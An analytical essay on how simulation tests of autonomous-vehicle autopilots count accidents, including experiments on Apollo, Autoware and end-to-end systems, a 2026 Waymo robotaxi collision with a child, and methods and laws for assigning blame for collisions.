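Li and colleagues' 2025 review of test methods collects five counts of accidents that the vehicle under test did not cause. The most extreme comes from the developers of DoppelTest, a test generator, who examined a method that places scripted cars at random and has each one hold a constant speed. According to *DynNPC* (2024), 240 hours of automatic generation produced 1,109 crashes, and a manual diagnosis attributed all of them to the scripted cars. A car that never changes speed will run into anything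 that stops in its path, which helps explain the result.

Another generator, AV-Fuzzer, searches for dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles. The review cites *DiaVio*, in which Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024) manually analysed AV-Fuzzer's 192 accidents and blamed other vehicles for 151 of them. They were developing a program that uses a language model to make such diagnoses automatically. Li and colleagues warn that the program's diagnoses sometimes differ from those of human judges.

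The figure for a third generator, DriveFuzz, comes from the paper on TM-fuzzer, a competing tool. The AuthSim paper gives a range for vehicles trained by reinforcement learning to cause trouble. Li and colleagues produced the fifth count themselves by manually analysing accidents from the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark.

| Source of the accidents | Accidents | Not caused by the vehicle under test |
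|---|---|---|
| Random starts, constant speeds | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (78.6%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32.3%) |
| Vehicles trained by reinforcement learning | 256 to 290 | 5.9% to 36.7% |
| Carla Leaderboard, normal traffic | 104 | 25 (24.0%) |

The shares vary too much for a tester to correct a collision count by subtracting a standard proportion. Each comes from researchers who were proposing their own method, which gave them a reason to look for faults in other methods. There is no sign that the researchers used a common definition of cause.

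A vehicle can often avoid an accident that someone else causes, so these counts do not show how many accidents were unavoidable. For example, the fuzzy safety model's driver avoided most of the collisions that CARS produced in city traffic. Some of the 151 accidents from AV-Fuzzer may have been avoidable too.

### Fifty-two accidents from four test cases

In DoppelTest, every simulated car runs a copy of the autopilot under test instead of following a script. DoppelTest's documentation states that at least one copy must be responsible for any violation. The cars also start from a standstill, so none begins too close to another to stop. A violation therefore shows that the autopilot failed, though someone still has to work out which copy was responsible.

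Raw accident counts can mislead even then. Of 330 scenarios from DoppelTest, 52 ended in an accident, but Li and colleagues found only four distinct test cases among them. The other 48 were variations of these four, with changes to objects that did not affect the autopilot's decision, such as a car behind the one it had to give way to. The accident rate of 15.8% therefore depends heavily on how often the search repeated the same four situations.

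The developers of DoppelTest sorted 123 violations by Apollo into eight categories of bug, and Chen and colleagues count types of collision instead of individual collisions. Counting types measures variety better than a total does, but the count includes types that the autopilot could not have prevented.

### Four autopilots with a safe way out

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested Apollo 8.0, Autoware.universe 1.0 and the built-in autopilots of two simulators, Carla 0.9.15 and LGSVL 2021.3. The results apply to those versions. Apollo and Autoware received the state of the simulated world directly, so their failures lie mainly in planning and control and are little evidence of how well their cameras or lidar work.

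The vehicle under test had to merge, change lanes, cross at a yield sign or cross at a traffic light. It started exactly one braking distance from the conflict, at speeds from 0 to 20 m/s depending on the manoeuvre. Li and colleagues placed the arriving and front vehicles at distances of up to 320 m. They began with 40 m steps, then added points around the critical values and wherever the autopilot switched from caution to progress. The same autopilot drove the arriving vehicle, so that vehicle could brake.

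They also removed sources of random variation by switching off Apollo's multithreading, making Autoware's modules run in step and fixing the random settings of the other two autopilots. This makes the results repeatable but leaves out any failures that occur only when the modules run in a different order.

Of 14,506 test cases, 3,962 (27.31%) revealed a defect. Only about a third of the defects were accidents.

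| Manoeuvre | Test cases | Accidents | Rule violations | Software failures | Blocking | Share with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 4,687 | 781 | not checked | 0 | 0 | 16.66% |
| Lane change | 5,967 | 403 | not checked | 667 | 212 | 21.48% |
| Yield-sign crossing | 3,622 | 221 | 1,598 | 0 | 0 | 50.22% |
| Traffic light | 230 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 34.78% |
| Total | 14,506 | 1,405 | 1,678 | 667 | 212 | 27.31% |

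"Blocking" means that the vehicle stopped partway through the manoeuvre, in the path of the arriving vehicle. Apollo accounts for all the blocking and software failures. In most of the rule violations, two vehicles were in the critical zone at the same time or one vehicle stopped inside it.

The ranking of the autopilots depends on which of these defects matter most to the reader.

| Autopilot | Share with any defect | Share with an accident |
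|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 30.5% | 0.5% |
| Autoware | 22.7% | 8.1% |
| Carla | 22.6% | 12.0% |
| LGSVL | 30.0% | 18.7% |

Apollo has the highest defect rate and by far the lowest accident rate. A single failure rate would hide this.

### Failures below the critical values

Some of these failures happened below the critical values, where the theory does not guarantee that the vehicle can go first safely. They are still the autopilot's fault, because every vehicle started with enough room to stop. LGSVL, for example, failed at yield signs even when the arriving vehicle was already at the critical zone and the front vehicle stood at its exit. No vehicle could have driven through in that situation, so the safe choice was to wait, which LGSVL could have done.

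This reasoning is strongest when the vehicle starts from a standstill at the line, since it only has to stay there. A vehicle that starts at speed has no margin. At 15 m/s, an autopilot that begins to brake 0.2 seconds late runs 3 m past the line. The 2024 experiment allows no extra distance for such delays.

The lack of a margin matters most at yield signs. In 1,061 of the 1,598 rule violations there, the vehicle under test let the other vehicle go first but entered the critical zone too soon or stopped inside it. A short delay in braking could produce the same result, so some of these cases may be false rejections. But delay cannot explain all of them, because whenever LGSVL gave way, it entered the critical zone to wait, even when it had started from a standstill.

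In each accident, the oracle assigned fault to the vehicle whose front end struck the other. This rule is crude, since a car that pulls out too late may be at fault even if it is hit from behind. The rule does not affect the totals, because the same autopilot drove both cars, but it makes the published split between the two cars an unreliable indicator of which decision was wrong.

### What the 27% measures

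Li and colleagues added test cases where the autopilot changed its behaviour, which is also where it was most likely to fail, so the 27.31% is not the share of real conflicts that these autopilots would get wrong. They ran 2,688 lane-change cases on Apollo but only 381 on Autoware, because Autoware never changed lanes and they had no reason to refine the grid. The total therefore gives Apollo's lane-change cases about seven times as much weight as Autoware's.

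Autoware's lane-change tests also show that a feasible test can still lead to false acceptance. Autoware stayed behind a stationary vehicle in all 381 cases, even when the other lane was clear, and the 2024 tally lists no defects. The check guaranteed that a safe policy existed, but the oracle did not count the failure to overtake as a defect. Li and colleagues later reclassified this behaviour as an overall performance failure.

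These results also have the duplicate problem. All eight of Apollo's merging accidents began from a standstill at the merge point with the arriving vehicle 90 m away. They differ only in the position of the front vehicle, which stood between 90 and 320 m ahead. By the standard Li and colleagues apply to DoppelTest, these look like one accident counted eight times. LGSVL likewise stopped inside the junction in all 53 of its traffic-light cases.

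The number of defects is thus a weak basis for comparing autopilots. The individual results are more informative because each shows a situation in which the autopilot had a safe option and did not take it.

### Four end-to-end autopilots

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with the end-to-end autopilots InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. These autopilots drive slowly, so they started at 0 or 4 m/s, usually with the arriving vehicle no more than 40 m away. The critical zone at crossings was 20 m long instead of 24 m.

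The table combines the failure rates for all eight autopilots. Each percentage is the share of test cases with a safety failure, including software failures and blocking.

| Autopilot | Merge | Lane change | Yield sign | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8% | 33.3% | 55.4% | 27.9% |
| Autoware | 18.0% | never moves over | 38.8% | 16.7% |
| Carla | 9.0% | 17.5% | 47.5% | none |
| LGSVL | 31.5% | 10.5% | 58.1% | all |
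| InterFuser | 6.8% | 16.3% | 65.5% | 6.7% |
| MILE | 9.5% | never moves over | 60.3% | 23.3% |
| Transfuser | 11.0% | never moves over | 71.5% | always waits |
| LMDrive | 7.4% | never moves over | almost all | all |

Li and colleagues report a figure of 61.2% for Autoware at yield signs in their review. This is the share of cases Autoware passed in 2024, so the table gives the share it failed instead.

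Both kinds of autopilot did fairly well at merging and badly at yield signs, where none of the end-to-end autopilots gave way safely. The end-to-end autopilots also made mistakes that the others did not. LMDrive, for example, often turned right at a junction when its route went straight on, and sometimes ended up on the pavement. In a separate test with no other traffic, it could not change lanes at all.

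Their behaviour also varied between runs of the same test case. In five runs of one merge, InterFuser had four different outcomes: it went first safely, waited safely, hit the arriving vehicle, and was hit by it. A tester who ran the case only once would have seen one of these outcomes by chance.

InterFuser's good score at traffic lights is misleading. The light in these tests turns yellow at the start, and InterFuser usually drove through in time. When Li and colleagues showed InterFuser and MILE a red light, both ran it. They may therefore have passed the yellow-light tests by ignoring the light, which works when there is just enough time to cross.

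Transfuser's caution is more justified. It starts 1.9 m from the junction at its top speed of 4 m/s and would have to travel 21.9 m before the cross traffic gets a green light 5 seconds later. That would take about 5.5 seconds, so its only safe policy is to wait.

### What the Carla Leaderboard missed

The same four end-to-end autopilots already had published scores from the Carla Leaderboard, which uses routes averaging between 0.6 and 1.6 km. The vehicle drives through normal traffic and meets staged hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing the road or traffic running a red light. Li and colleagues ran four sets of routes in version 1.0 of the Leaderboard, the version for which those scores were available.

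The score is the percentage of the route that the vehicle completes, multiplied by a penalty for each incident. Hitting a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, hitting a pedestrian by 0.5 and running a red light by 0.7. An autopilot that finishes its route after two collisions with vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. If another driver caused one of them, a score that penalized only the collisions the autopilot caused would be 60.

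Considering responsibility for accidents changes how the driving systems compare. Transfuser came second on all four sets of routes, with scores between 49.1 and 76.1, but it caused 37 of the 79 accidents in normal traffic for which Li and colleagues blamed the vehicle under test. The Leaderboard sometimes recorded the same accident several times when two vehicles stayed in contact.

In the staged tests with pedestrians and cyclists, MILE had 137 accidents, compared with 19 for the other three autopilots together. Li and colleagues consider such accidents hard to avoid completely, because the pedestrian or cyclist keeps moving and can run into the side of the vehicle. This raises the question of whether a safe control policy existed in every test.

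Their own measurements suggest that this excuses too much. A staged pedestrian starts at least 12 m ahead, and MILE needs only 2.4 m to stop from 5 m/s, so it would usually have had room to stop if it had reacted promptly. LMDrive's low count is less impressive than it looks because it completed only 24% to 54% of the routes on average, but InterFuser and Transfuser completed most of theirs. Applying the A/D functions to each accident would show how many of the 137 were avoidable.

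The Leaderboard produced few accidents in the situations that the 2025 experiment focused on. InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive had none at merges, and InterFuser and LMDrive had none at junctions with priority rules. The critical test cases produced accidents for all four autopilots in both situations. In the Leaderboard, the surrounding cars start from a standstill on random routes, so they seldom reach a junction at the most difficult moment for the vehicle under test.

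The Leaderboard, in turn, revealed faults that the critical test cases missed, because these faults arise in ordinary driving with no close conflict. Autopilots ran lights that had been red for some time, ignored stop signs and left their lane on sharp bends. InterFuser usually stops in the middle of the road at a red light and then waits through several changes of the signal. Li and colleagues conclude that testers need both methods.

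### Does passing a hard test cover the easier ones?

Testing at the boundary saves effort only if a pass there says something about the cases further away. Li and colleagues call an autopilot rational if passing a hard test case implies passing the easier ones. For given values of x_e and v_e, this means that

*if the autopilot goes first safely at (x_a, x_f), it also does so at every (x_a′, x_f′) with x_a′ ≥ x_a and x_f′ ≥ x_f.*

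An autopilot can break this rule when it has more space, either by having an accident or by waiting and holding up traffic.

Li and colleagues found that five of the eight autopilots were not rational. Apollo failed easier cases in 3.9% of its lane-change tests and waited needlessly in 12.7% of its merging tests. Four end-to-end autopilots failed easier cases in 1.7% to 7.3% of the relevant tests. These were merging and lane-change tests for InterFuser, merging tests for Transfuser and LMDrive, and traffic-light tests for MILE.

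These figures probably understate the problem for Apollo. With the arriving vehicle 90 m away, Apollo merged safely when the front vehicle was 5 to 30 m ahead, waited when it was 35 to 85 m ahead, and caused an accident when it was farther ahead. The eight accidents are irrational by the definition above, but the review classes them as failures in the transition from caution to progress. Autoware, Carla and LGSVL showed no irrational behaviour. For Autoware's lane changes, this is little evidence of rational behaviour, because Autoware never went first and so could not break the rule.

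For the end-to-end autopilots, chance may explain part of the inconsistency. In four merges where InterFuser had plenty of space, it had an accident in one run out of five, although it passed all five runs of a harder case. An autopilot that fails 20% of the time has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of passing five runs in a row, so InterFuser may have been lucky in the harder case. A tester would need about 300 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time.

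Some other changes affect the result even though they shouldn't. According to Li and colleagues, some autopilots pass a test case but fail it after the tester rotates the whole scene on the map. LMDrive merged safely ahead of a car 35 m away. When a second car followed 10 m behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although it could still have merged safely ahead of them.

### Starting again halfway

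The second property is determinacy. An autopilot is determinate if it would continue in the same way when restarted from any state it passed through during a test, with the other vehicles where they were at that moment. If it passes the test from the starting state, it would therefore also pass from every later state in the run.

Determinacy differs from determinism, which means that the same test always gives the same result. A deterministic autopilot can still behave differently when a test begins halfway through a manoeuvre.

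In one test, the Carla autopilot approached a yield-sign crossing at 5 m/s from 11.05 m away, with the arriving vehicle at 27.6 m and the front vehicle at 12.6 m. It accelerated through the critical zone and stopped in time. At 2.7 m into that run, it was travelling at 6.3 m/s and the arriving vehicle was 20.75 m away. Li and colleagues then started a new test from that state, and the autopilot accelerated more gently and collided with the arriving vehicle.

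None of the eight autopilots was determinate when accelerating, and only LGSVL was determinate when braking. The lack of additivity described earlier made the other seven indeterminate when braking.

Some of these failures may therefore be less serious than they appear. Some autopilots might prove determinate if testers also restored the vehicle's acceleration at the restart.

### How much one pass proves

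Together, the two properties would greatly reduce the number of test cases needed. A test case for a merge or a yield-sign crossing has four variables: x_e, v_e, x_a and x_f. With 20 values for each, there are 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations. For a rational autopilot, the tester can fix x_a and x_f at their critical values, which leaves 400 combinations. If the autopilot is also determinate, the tester can start from the greatest distance only, which leaves 20 cases, one for each starting speed.

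Monotonic A/D functions reduce the number of tests further, because tests at two speeds can cover the speeds between them. Starting at the lower speed requires a larger gap to the arriving vehicle, and starting at the higher speed requires more room behind the front vehicle, so the tester uses the larger value of each distance. For Apollo merging from 17.3 m at 5 to 10 m/s, these are about 117 m to the arriving vehicle and 21.8 m to the front vehicle.

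Testers cannot skip test cases in this way for most of the tested autopilots. If Apollo merges safely with the arriving vehicle at its critical distance, the tester learns only about that test case and perhaps its close neighbours. But a single accident in a feasible test case shows a fault whether or not the autopilot is rational, so the method is much better at finding faults than at showing that there are none.

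Li and colleagues want developers to build rationality and determinacy into autopilots from the start, and doubt that anyone can guarantee rationality in an end-to-end system. Their results give this doubt some support, since all four end-to-end autopilots were irrational and only one of the four conventional ones was. But the end-to-end autopilots were the only ones whose results varied between runs, and they are small, slow research systems.

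### Do the results apply to commercial fleets?

These results may not apply to companies' own autopilots, because companies may build them with much more care than open-source projects can. Li and colleagues raised this objection in 2024 and replied that their findings agree with what people have observed on real roads. That reply is too quick, because Waymo's record of serious crashes is far better than that of human drivers, and nothing in these experiments contradicts it.

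Some of the tested systems are also poor stand-ins for a robotaxi. LGSVL's car stops and accelerates in ways that no real car could, and the end-to-end autopilots drive at the speed of a bicycle. Apollo is closer to commercial practice, but the tests used an open version with its own settings in a simulator. The 27.31% figure is therefore not valid evidence about the safety of robotaxis.

The problem persists in newer software, at least in open-source systems. The February 2025 version of Autoware that Tran and colleagues tested still had collisions that a careful driver would have avoided.

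Li and colleagues argue that the dangerous combinations of distance and speed often span only a few metres of distance, so one simulated car may never meet them, but a large fleet eventually will. The fleet meets them only as often as traffic happens to produce them. Li and colleagues therefore consider incidents per mile a superficial measure and would rather know how many conflicts the vehicles met and how each one ended.

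They understate the value of mileage, the only one of these measures that includes real sensors, real drivers and hazards that no tester thought of. But an operator could supply both mileage and test results. It knows its vehicles' braking and acceleration limits and could run the same merges and crossings on its own software, including the easier cases beyond the boundary. Those results would show whether irrational behaviour is a weakness specific to open-source autopilots or a more general one.

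## From an avoidable collision to blame

Li and colleagues consider an autopilot responsible for a failure if a tester shows that the autopilot could have avoided it. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* likewise presents its count of avoidable collisions as a measure of responsibility. But an avoidable collision may be somebody else's fault, and a vehicle can also be to blame for a collision that it could no longer avoid.

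*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives an example from one author's family. A driver braked for a yellow light, and a lorry hit the car from behind. In the article's model, the vehicles collide whenever the car brakes, whatever the lorry driver does next. Driving on would have avoided the collision, and Li and colleagues' rules allow a vehicle to enter a junction on yellow. If the car had been the vehicle under test, the existence check would therefore have counted the collision against it. The lorry driver would have escaped blame, because nothing the driver did by then could have prevented the collision. Most people would blame the lorry driver, who was presumably following too closely before the light changed, but the model begins too late to include that mistake.

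### Where the check starts

On a road, the vehicle's own driving brought it to the speed and position that a tester would set at the start of a simulation, so its mistake may lie in that earlier driving.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s along a narrow lane towards a bend, where a hedge hides everything more than 16 m ahead. A broken-down car blocks the lane. The autopilot brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as the obstacle comes into view, but the car hits it one second later at 12 m/s.

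| Time before impact | Distance to the obstacle | Result of full braking from that moment | Obstacle in view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 76 m | Stops 51 m short | No |
| 1.45 s | 25 m | Just stops in time | No |
| 1 s | 16 m | Hits it at 12 m/s | Yes, for the first time |

A tester who starts the check one second before impact finds no safe policy and excuses the autopilot. A tester who starts it four seconds before impact finds one and blames the autopilot. The second verdict is right, but full braking at that point would have meant reacting to something the car could not detect. The autopilot's mistake was driving too fast, because a car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within 16 m only from 16 m/s or less. With a delay of 0.3 seconds before braking, the limit falls to 13.8 m/s. The car had 60 m to slow from 20 to 16 m/s, and gentle braking at 2 m/s² would have taken only 36 m.

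Now suppose the road is straight and open, and a tree falls across it 16 m ahead of the same car. The speeds and distances are identical, so the check gives the same two answers, but this time the autopilot had no reason to slow down beforehand. The check cannot distinguish the two cases because it searches for a path with the whole future already known.

To exclude hindsight, the tester has to look for a rule for choosing speeds instead of a single path:

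*A collision was avoidable without hindsight if some rule, using only what the vehicle could perceive at each moment, avoids it and is also safe in every other course of events that the tester counts as foreseeable.*

A rule of driving slowly enough to stop within the visible distance meets this condition on the bend. If falling trees count as foreseeable, the only rule that meets it on the open road is to drive at a crawl everywhere, which would make the vehicle useless. The tester therefore has to decide what counts as foreseeable, just as RSS includes assumptions about hidden cars.

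The starting moment also affects how to read the 2024 experiments. Li and colleagues chose each vehicle's approach speed and placed it exactly one braking distance from the conflict. Their results therefore show whether an autopilot made a good decision at that point, but not whether it would have approached at a sensible speed. If they had placed the vehicle a few metres closer, a collision might have been unavoidable and therefore no evidence against the autopilot. The collision would count against an autopilot that had driven itself into the same position.

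A longer run solves part of this problem. If the vehicle starts from a standstill, as in DoppelTest, the autopilot controls everything the vehicle does before the collision. But checking further back also finds more irrelevant ways to avoid the collision, such as setting off ten seconds later. A better method is to look for the earliest point at which the vehicle departed from good driving and test whether correcting that mistake would have prevented the collision. In the bend example, that is when the car should have started to slow down.

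### A child outside a school

The starting moment matters in a real case. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by America's National Transportation Safety Board, describes the collision. The girl got out of the last of five cars queueing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The robotaxi was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h). The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) before the point of impact. The robotaxi braked but hit her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

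Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the robotaxi detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo estimates from its driver model that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company says the difference demonstrates its system's safety benefit.

Waymo did not name the model. A news story, *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), describes it as the predecessor of a model that the company introduced in June 2026, which suggests that it was NIEON. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022), Waymo's researchers explain that NIEON copies the automated vehicle's behaviour, including its speed, until the conflict starts. They distinguish *conflict avoidance*, such as slowing down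 where the view is blocked, from *collision avoidance*, the emergency braking or steering once a conflict has started, and NIEON assesses only the latter.

If the 14 mph figure came from NIEON, the imaginary human was also driving past the queue at 17 mph. The comparison supports Waymo's claim that its vehicle reacted and braked better than a person would have, but it cannot show whether a careful person would have driven more slowly outside a school at drop-off time.

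A small difference in speed might have mattered. At a constant deceleration, a car needs the same distance to slow from 17 to 6 mph as to stop from √(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph. A car that began to brake just as hard at the same point, but from 15 mph, would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl. This estimate is rough because she was moving and a slower car would have arrived slightly later.

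The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating how the robotaxi approached the scene as well as how it reacted. Five days after the collision, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the robotaxi "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby (NHTSA, 2026). The agency expects to examine whether the system keeps to posted speed limits. Its summary mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, all of which a careful driver might have treated as reasons to slow down. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March, and both investigations were still open in June.

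The Reference Driver (ReD), a new model from Waymo and Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026), could help to answer the regulator's question. It simulates how a careful driver revises beliefs about other people's intentions and then chooses to brake, swerve or do both. Unlike NIEON, it can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and so never enters the conflict. A tester could start ReD at the point where the robotaxi turned into the street and see how fast it drove past the queue. Waymo developed both the vehicle and the standard for judging it, so it matters that people outside the company can run such comparisons with the research code, which Waymo has released for non-commercial use.

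### Harm that better driving would have reduced

A collision may already have been unavoidable when the girl appeared. A check that returns only "avoidable" or "unavoidable" would then give the same result for an impact at 6 mph and one at 14 mph, although the slower impact has less than a fifth of the energy.

A tester can measure the difference by comparing the harm that the autopilot caused with the least harm that any policy could have achieved. With h(p, s) for the harm when the vehicle follows policy p and the other road users do s,

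excess harm = h(p, s) − min h(p′, s),

where the minimum covers every policy p′ within the vehicle's limits. In a feasible test case the minimum is zero, so all the harm is excess.

The earlier car with weak brakes hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s even if it brakes at once. If its autopilot waits half a second, the car hits at 12.6 m/s, with twice the energy. The collision is unavoidable, but the autopilot's delay is to blame for half of that energy.

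Scanlon and colleagues used this kind of measure on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. They put Waymo's autopilot in the place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's sudden action, and left out crashes in which another vehicle hit it from behind. In the remaining 16 conflicts, Waymo's autopilot prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. With so few conflicts, a difference of two collisions is weak evidence. The injury estimates are more informative because they also use the collisions that neither driver prevented. Waymo's autopilot reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%. Waymo's autopilot did better than NIEON in every simulated event.

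A single total for harm can hide who is hurt. For example, a swerve might spare two passengers but injure a cyclist. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that automated vehicles should not shift risk onto vulnerable people even if total harm falls. A tester who scores harm should therefore record it separately for each road user.

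### When both drivers contributed

Often another road user breaks a rule but the vehicle under test could still have avoided the collision. Suppose the vehicle has priority and is travelling at 15 m/s. A driver ignores a stop sign and pulls out when the vehicle is 30 m from the point where their routes cross. The vehicle needs 14 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², so its autopilot has about a second to react. The autopilot does nothing, and the cars collide.

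Under the existence check, the autopilot is to blame because it could have braked. Under RSS, both drivers are to blame, one for failing to yield and the other for failing to carry out a legal evasive manoeuvre. Under Li and colleagues' rights-based responsibility, only the driver who ignored the stop sign is at fault.

Under the front-end rule from the 2024 experiments, blame depends on timing. If the other driver reaches the crossing point first, the vehicle under test runs into the side of the other car and is blamed. If the other driver arrives a third of a second later, the other car runs into the side of the vehicle under test and is blamed instead, even though the autopilot did not respond to the danger in either case.

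The rule also gave doubtful results in the experiments. In 15 of the lane-change tests, Apollo started at 10 m/s with the arriving vehicle 60 m from the conflict, changed lanes, and was still in the arriving vehicle's path when that vehicle hit it. Under the rule, the arriving vehicle is to blame. But Apollo could have stayed in its lane, as it did in tests where the front vehicle was no more than 35 m ahead. With the values used earlier for the RSS formula, a car at the road's speed limit of 80 km/h needs a gap of 90 m behind a car at 10 m/s, so Apollo cut in unsafely. The arriving vehicle may also have been able to avoid the collision, since it had about 30 m left when Apollo completed the lane change.

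| Collision | Existence check blames | RSS blames | Front-end rule blames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot ignores a car running a stop sign and hits its side | Autopilot | Both | Autopilot |
| The same, but the other car hits the side of the vehicle under test | Autopilot | Both | Other driver |
| Vehicle under test brakes for a yellow light and a lorry hits it from behind | Autopilot | Lorry driver | Lorry driver |
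| Apollo changes lanes and the arriving vehicle runs into it | Apollo, in the car changing lanes | The same, and the arriving vehicle if it could have braked in time | Arriving vehicle |

The front-end rule resembles the common legal presumption that a driver who runs into the car ahead was following too closely. The driver can rebut that presumption in court by showing that the other car cut in. An oracle that used the rule as a starting point would need a similar exception.

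None of these methods measures how much each driver contributed to the collision. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this with an example of two automated vehicles meeting at an uncontrolled junction in snow. If they try to stop, vehicle A has a 20% chance of failing and vehicle B has a 60% chance. If these chances are independent and the vehicles collide only when neither stops, the chance of a collision when both try is 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. It rises to 60% if only A drives on, and to 20% if only B does. A's decision to drive on therefore adds 48 percentage points to the risk, while B's adds 8. If A drives on and B brakes but slides into it, a tester who looks only at the crash might blame B, although A's choice did far more to cause it.

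### Who removed the safe options?

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* criticises RSS for assigning responsibility without explicitly considering causation, which courts usually require. It develops FeAR, a measure that *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023) introduced for a simple grid world. Under FeAR, one road user is causally responsible for what happens to another to the extent that it takes away the other's safe options.

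To calculate the score, the tester first works out which combinations of acceleration and direction would keep road user j out of a collision over a short period. Let V be the size of that set if road user i does what people would normally expect, and V′ its size given what i actually does. Then

FeAR = (V − V′)/V.

For example, a driver has 40 safe combinations if the car in the next lane stays there and 10 if it cuts in. The cut-in scores (40 − 10)/40 = 0.75. A cut-in that leaves no safe combination scores 1, which means complete causal responsibility. A car that makes room for the driver gets a negative score.

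When a vehicle had no safe option left, the existence check shows only that the collision was unavoidable, whereas FeAR can identify who made it unavoidable. FeAR also gives partial scores when the vehicle still had a few safe options.

The individual score fails when two road users block the same option. Suppose a driver can escape only by moving left, but two cars are in the way. Removing only one car would leave the route blocked, so each car scores zero. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate scores for groups in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*. In their example of a robot crossing a stream of pedestrians, the robot and one pedestrian together remove two of another pedestrian's possible moves, although neither has any effect alone. The group score measures their joint influence but does not determine how to divide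 the blame between them.

The scores depend on what the tester counts as expected behaviour. George and colleagues use standing still as the expected action for everyone, so a pedestrian who walks onto a crossing with the right of way would get a positive score for reducing a driver's options. That may correctly describe what caused the reduction, but it is no reason to blame the pedestrian. A tester could instead use the RSS rules as the expected behaviour, but the scores would then depend on the RSS assumptions.

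FeAR also has the starting-moment problem. If the calculation starts one second before the collision on the bend, the moving car has no safe option left, so its score for responsibility for its own path is zero. The broken-down car is doing what anyone would expect, so it also scores zero. FeAR would assign responsibility to nobody, because the moving car had used up its safe options before the calculation began.

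### What a court would ask

Legal tests cover much that a feasibility check leaves out, including what the driver could have known and how the vehicle got into danger.

Negligence is the most familiar basis for blame. Koopman and Widen define it as behaviour that falls short of the care a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. A prudent driver would have slowed down for a blind bend and braked for a yellow light, but would not have slowed down for a tree that had yet to fall. If the check for a safe control policy starts early enough, it finds one in all three cases, even though failing to slow down for the tree would not be negligent.

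British law adopts a similar standard for automated vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to improve road safety overall. This standard determines which vehicles may drive themselves and applies to their driving as a whole, so one avoidable collision does not show that a vehicle falls short of it. The Act also requires an acceptably low risk of traffic offences, whether or not they lead to a collision. In June 2025, the government said it planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

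The Road Traffic Act 1988 defines careless driving by a human as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. A court must consider the circumstances the driver knew about and those the driver could be expected to know about, so it cannot use the hindsight that the existence check relies on. Compensation does not have to wait for a finding of blame. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The insurer may pay less if the victim contributed to the accident.

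Germany's road traffic law uses the word "unavoidable", but in a narrower sense than testers do. A vehicle's keeper is liable for the damage it causes, even if the keeper is not at fault. When two vehicles collide, a court divides the damage largely according to how far each side caused it. A keeper is not liable to the other side if the collision was an "unavoidable event", which requires that both keeper and driver took every care the circumstances demanded. This defence is not available if the vehicle had a defect or its equipment failed. Nor does it apply to claims by pedestrians, for which the keeper is liable except in cases of force majeure.

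The German Federal Court of Justice addressed the starting-moment problem in a 1992 judgment. It held that a court must ask whether an ideal driver would have got into the dangerous situation, and also how that driver would have reacted to it. A perfect reaction that comes too late does not make an accident unavoidable. The case concerned a motorist who had exceeded the recommended motorway speed of 130 km/h. To use the defence that the accident was unavoidable, such a driver must prove that an accident with comparably severe consequences would have happened at 130 km/h. The court thus considered reduced harm as well as avoided collisions.

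Product liability shifts attention from the driving to the design. The European Union's directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the victim does not have to prove negligence. If a defect and another driver's mistake together cause the damage, that mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. A developer could hardly defend a late stop by citing gentle braking settings, because those settings are part of the product.

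Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk. A safe path through one test case does not prove that such a design exists. Software that brakes earlier in that case might brake needlessly in many others. To support a design-defect claim, an engineer would have to change the software, repeat the test and show that the change does not create greater dangers elsewhere.

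### A human duty of care for a computer driver

Koopman and Widen want developers to keep the computer from driving negligently as well as reduce the total number of deaths. They imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90% but causes every remaining death by rolling through stop signs. The fleet is a great success if judged by total risk, but each remaining death results from driving that would breach a human driver's duty to pedestrians and that nobody would excuse in a person.

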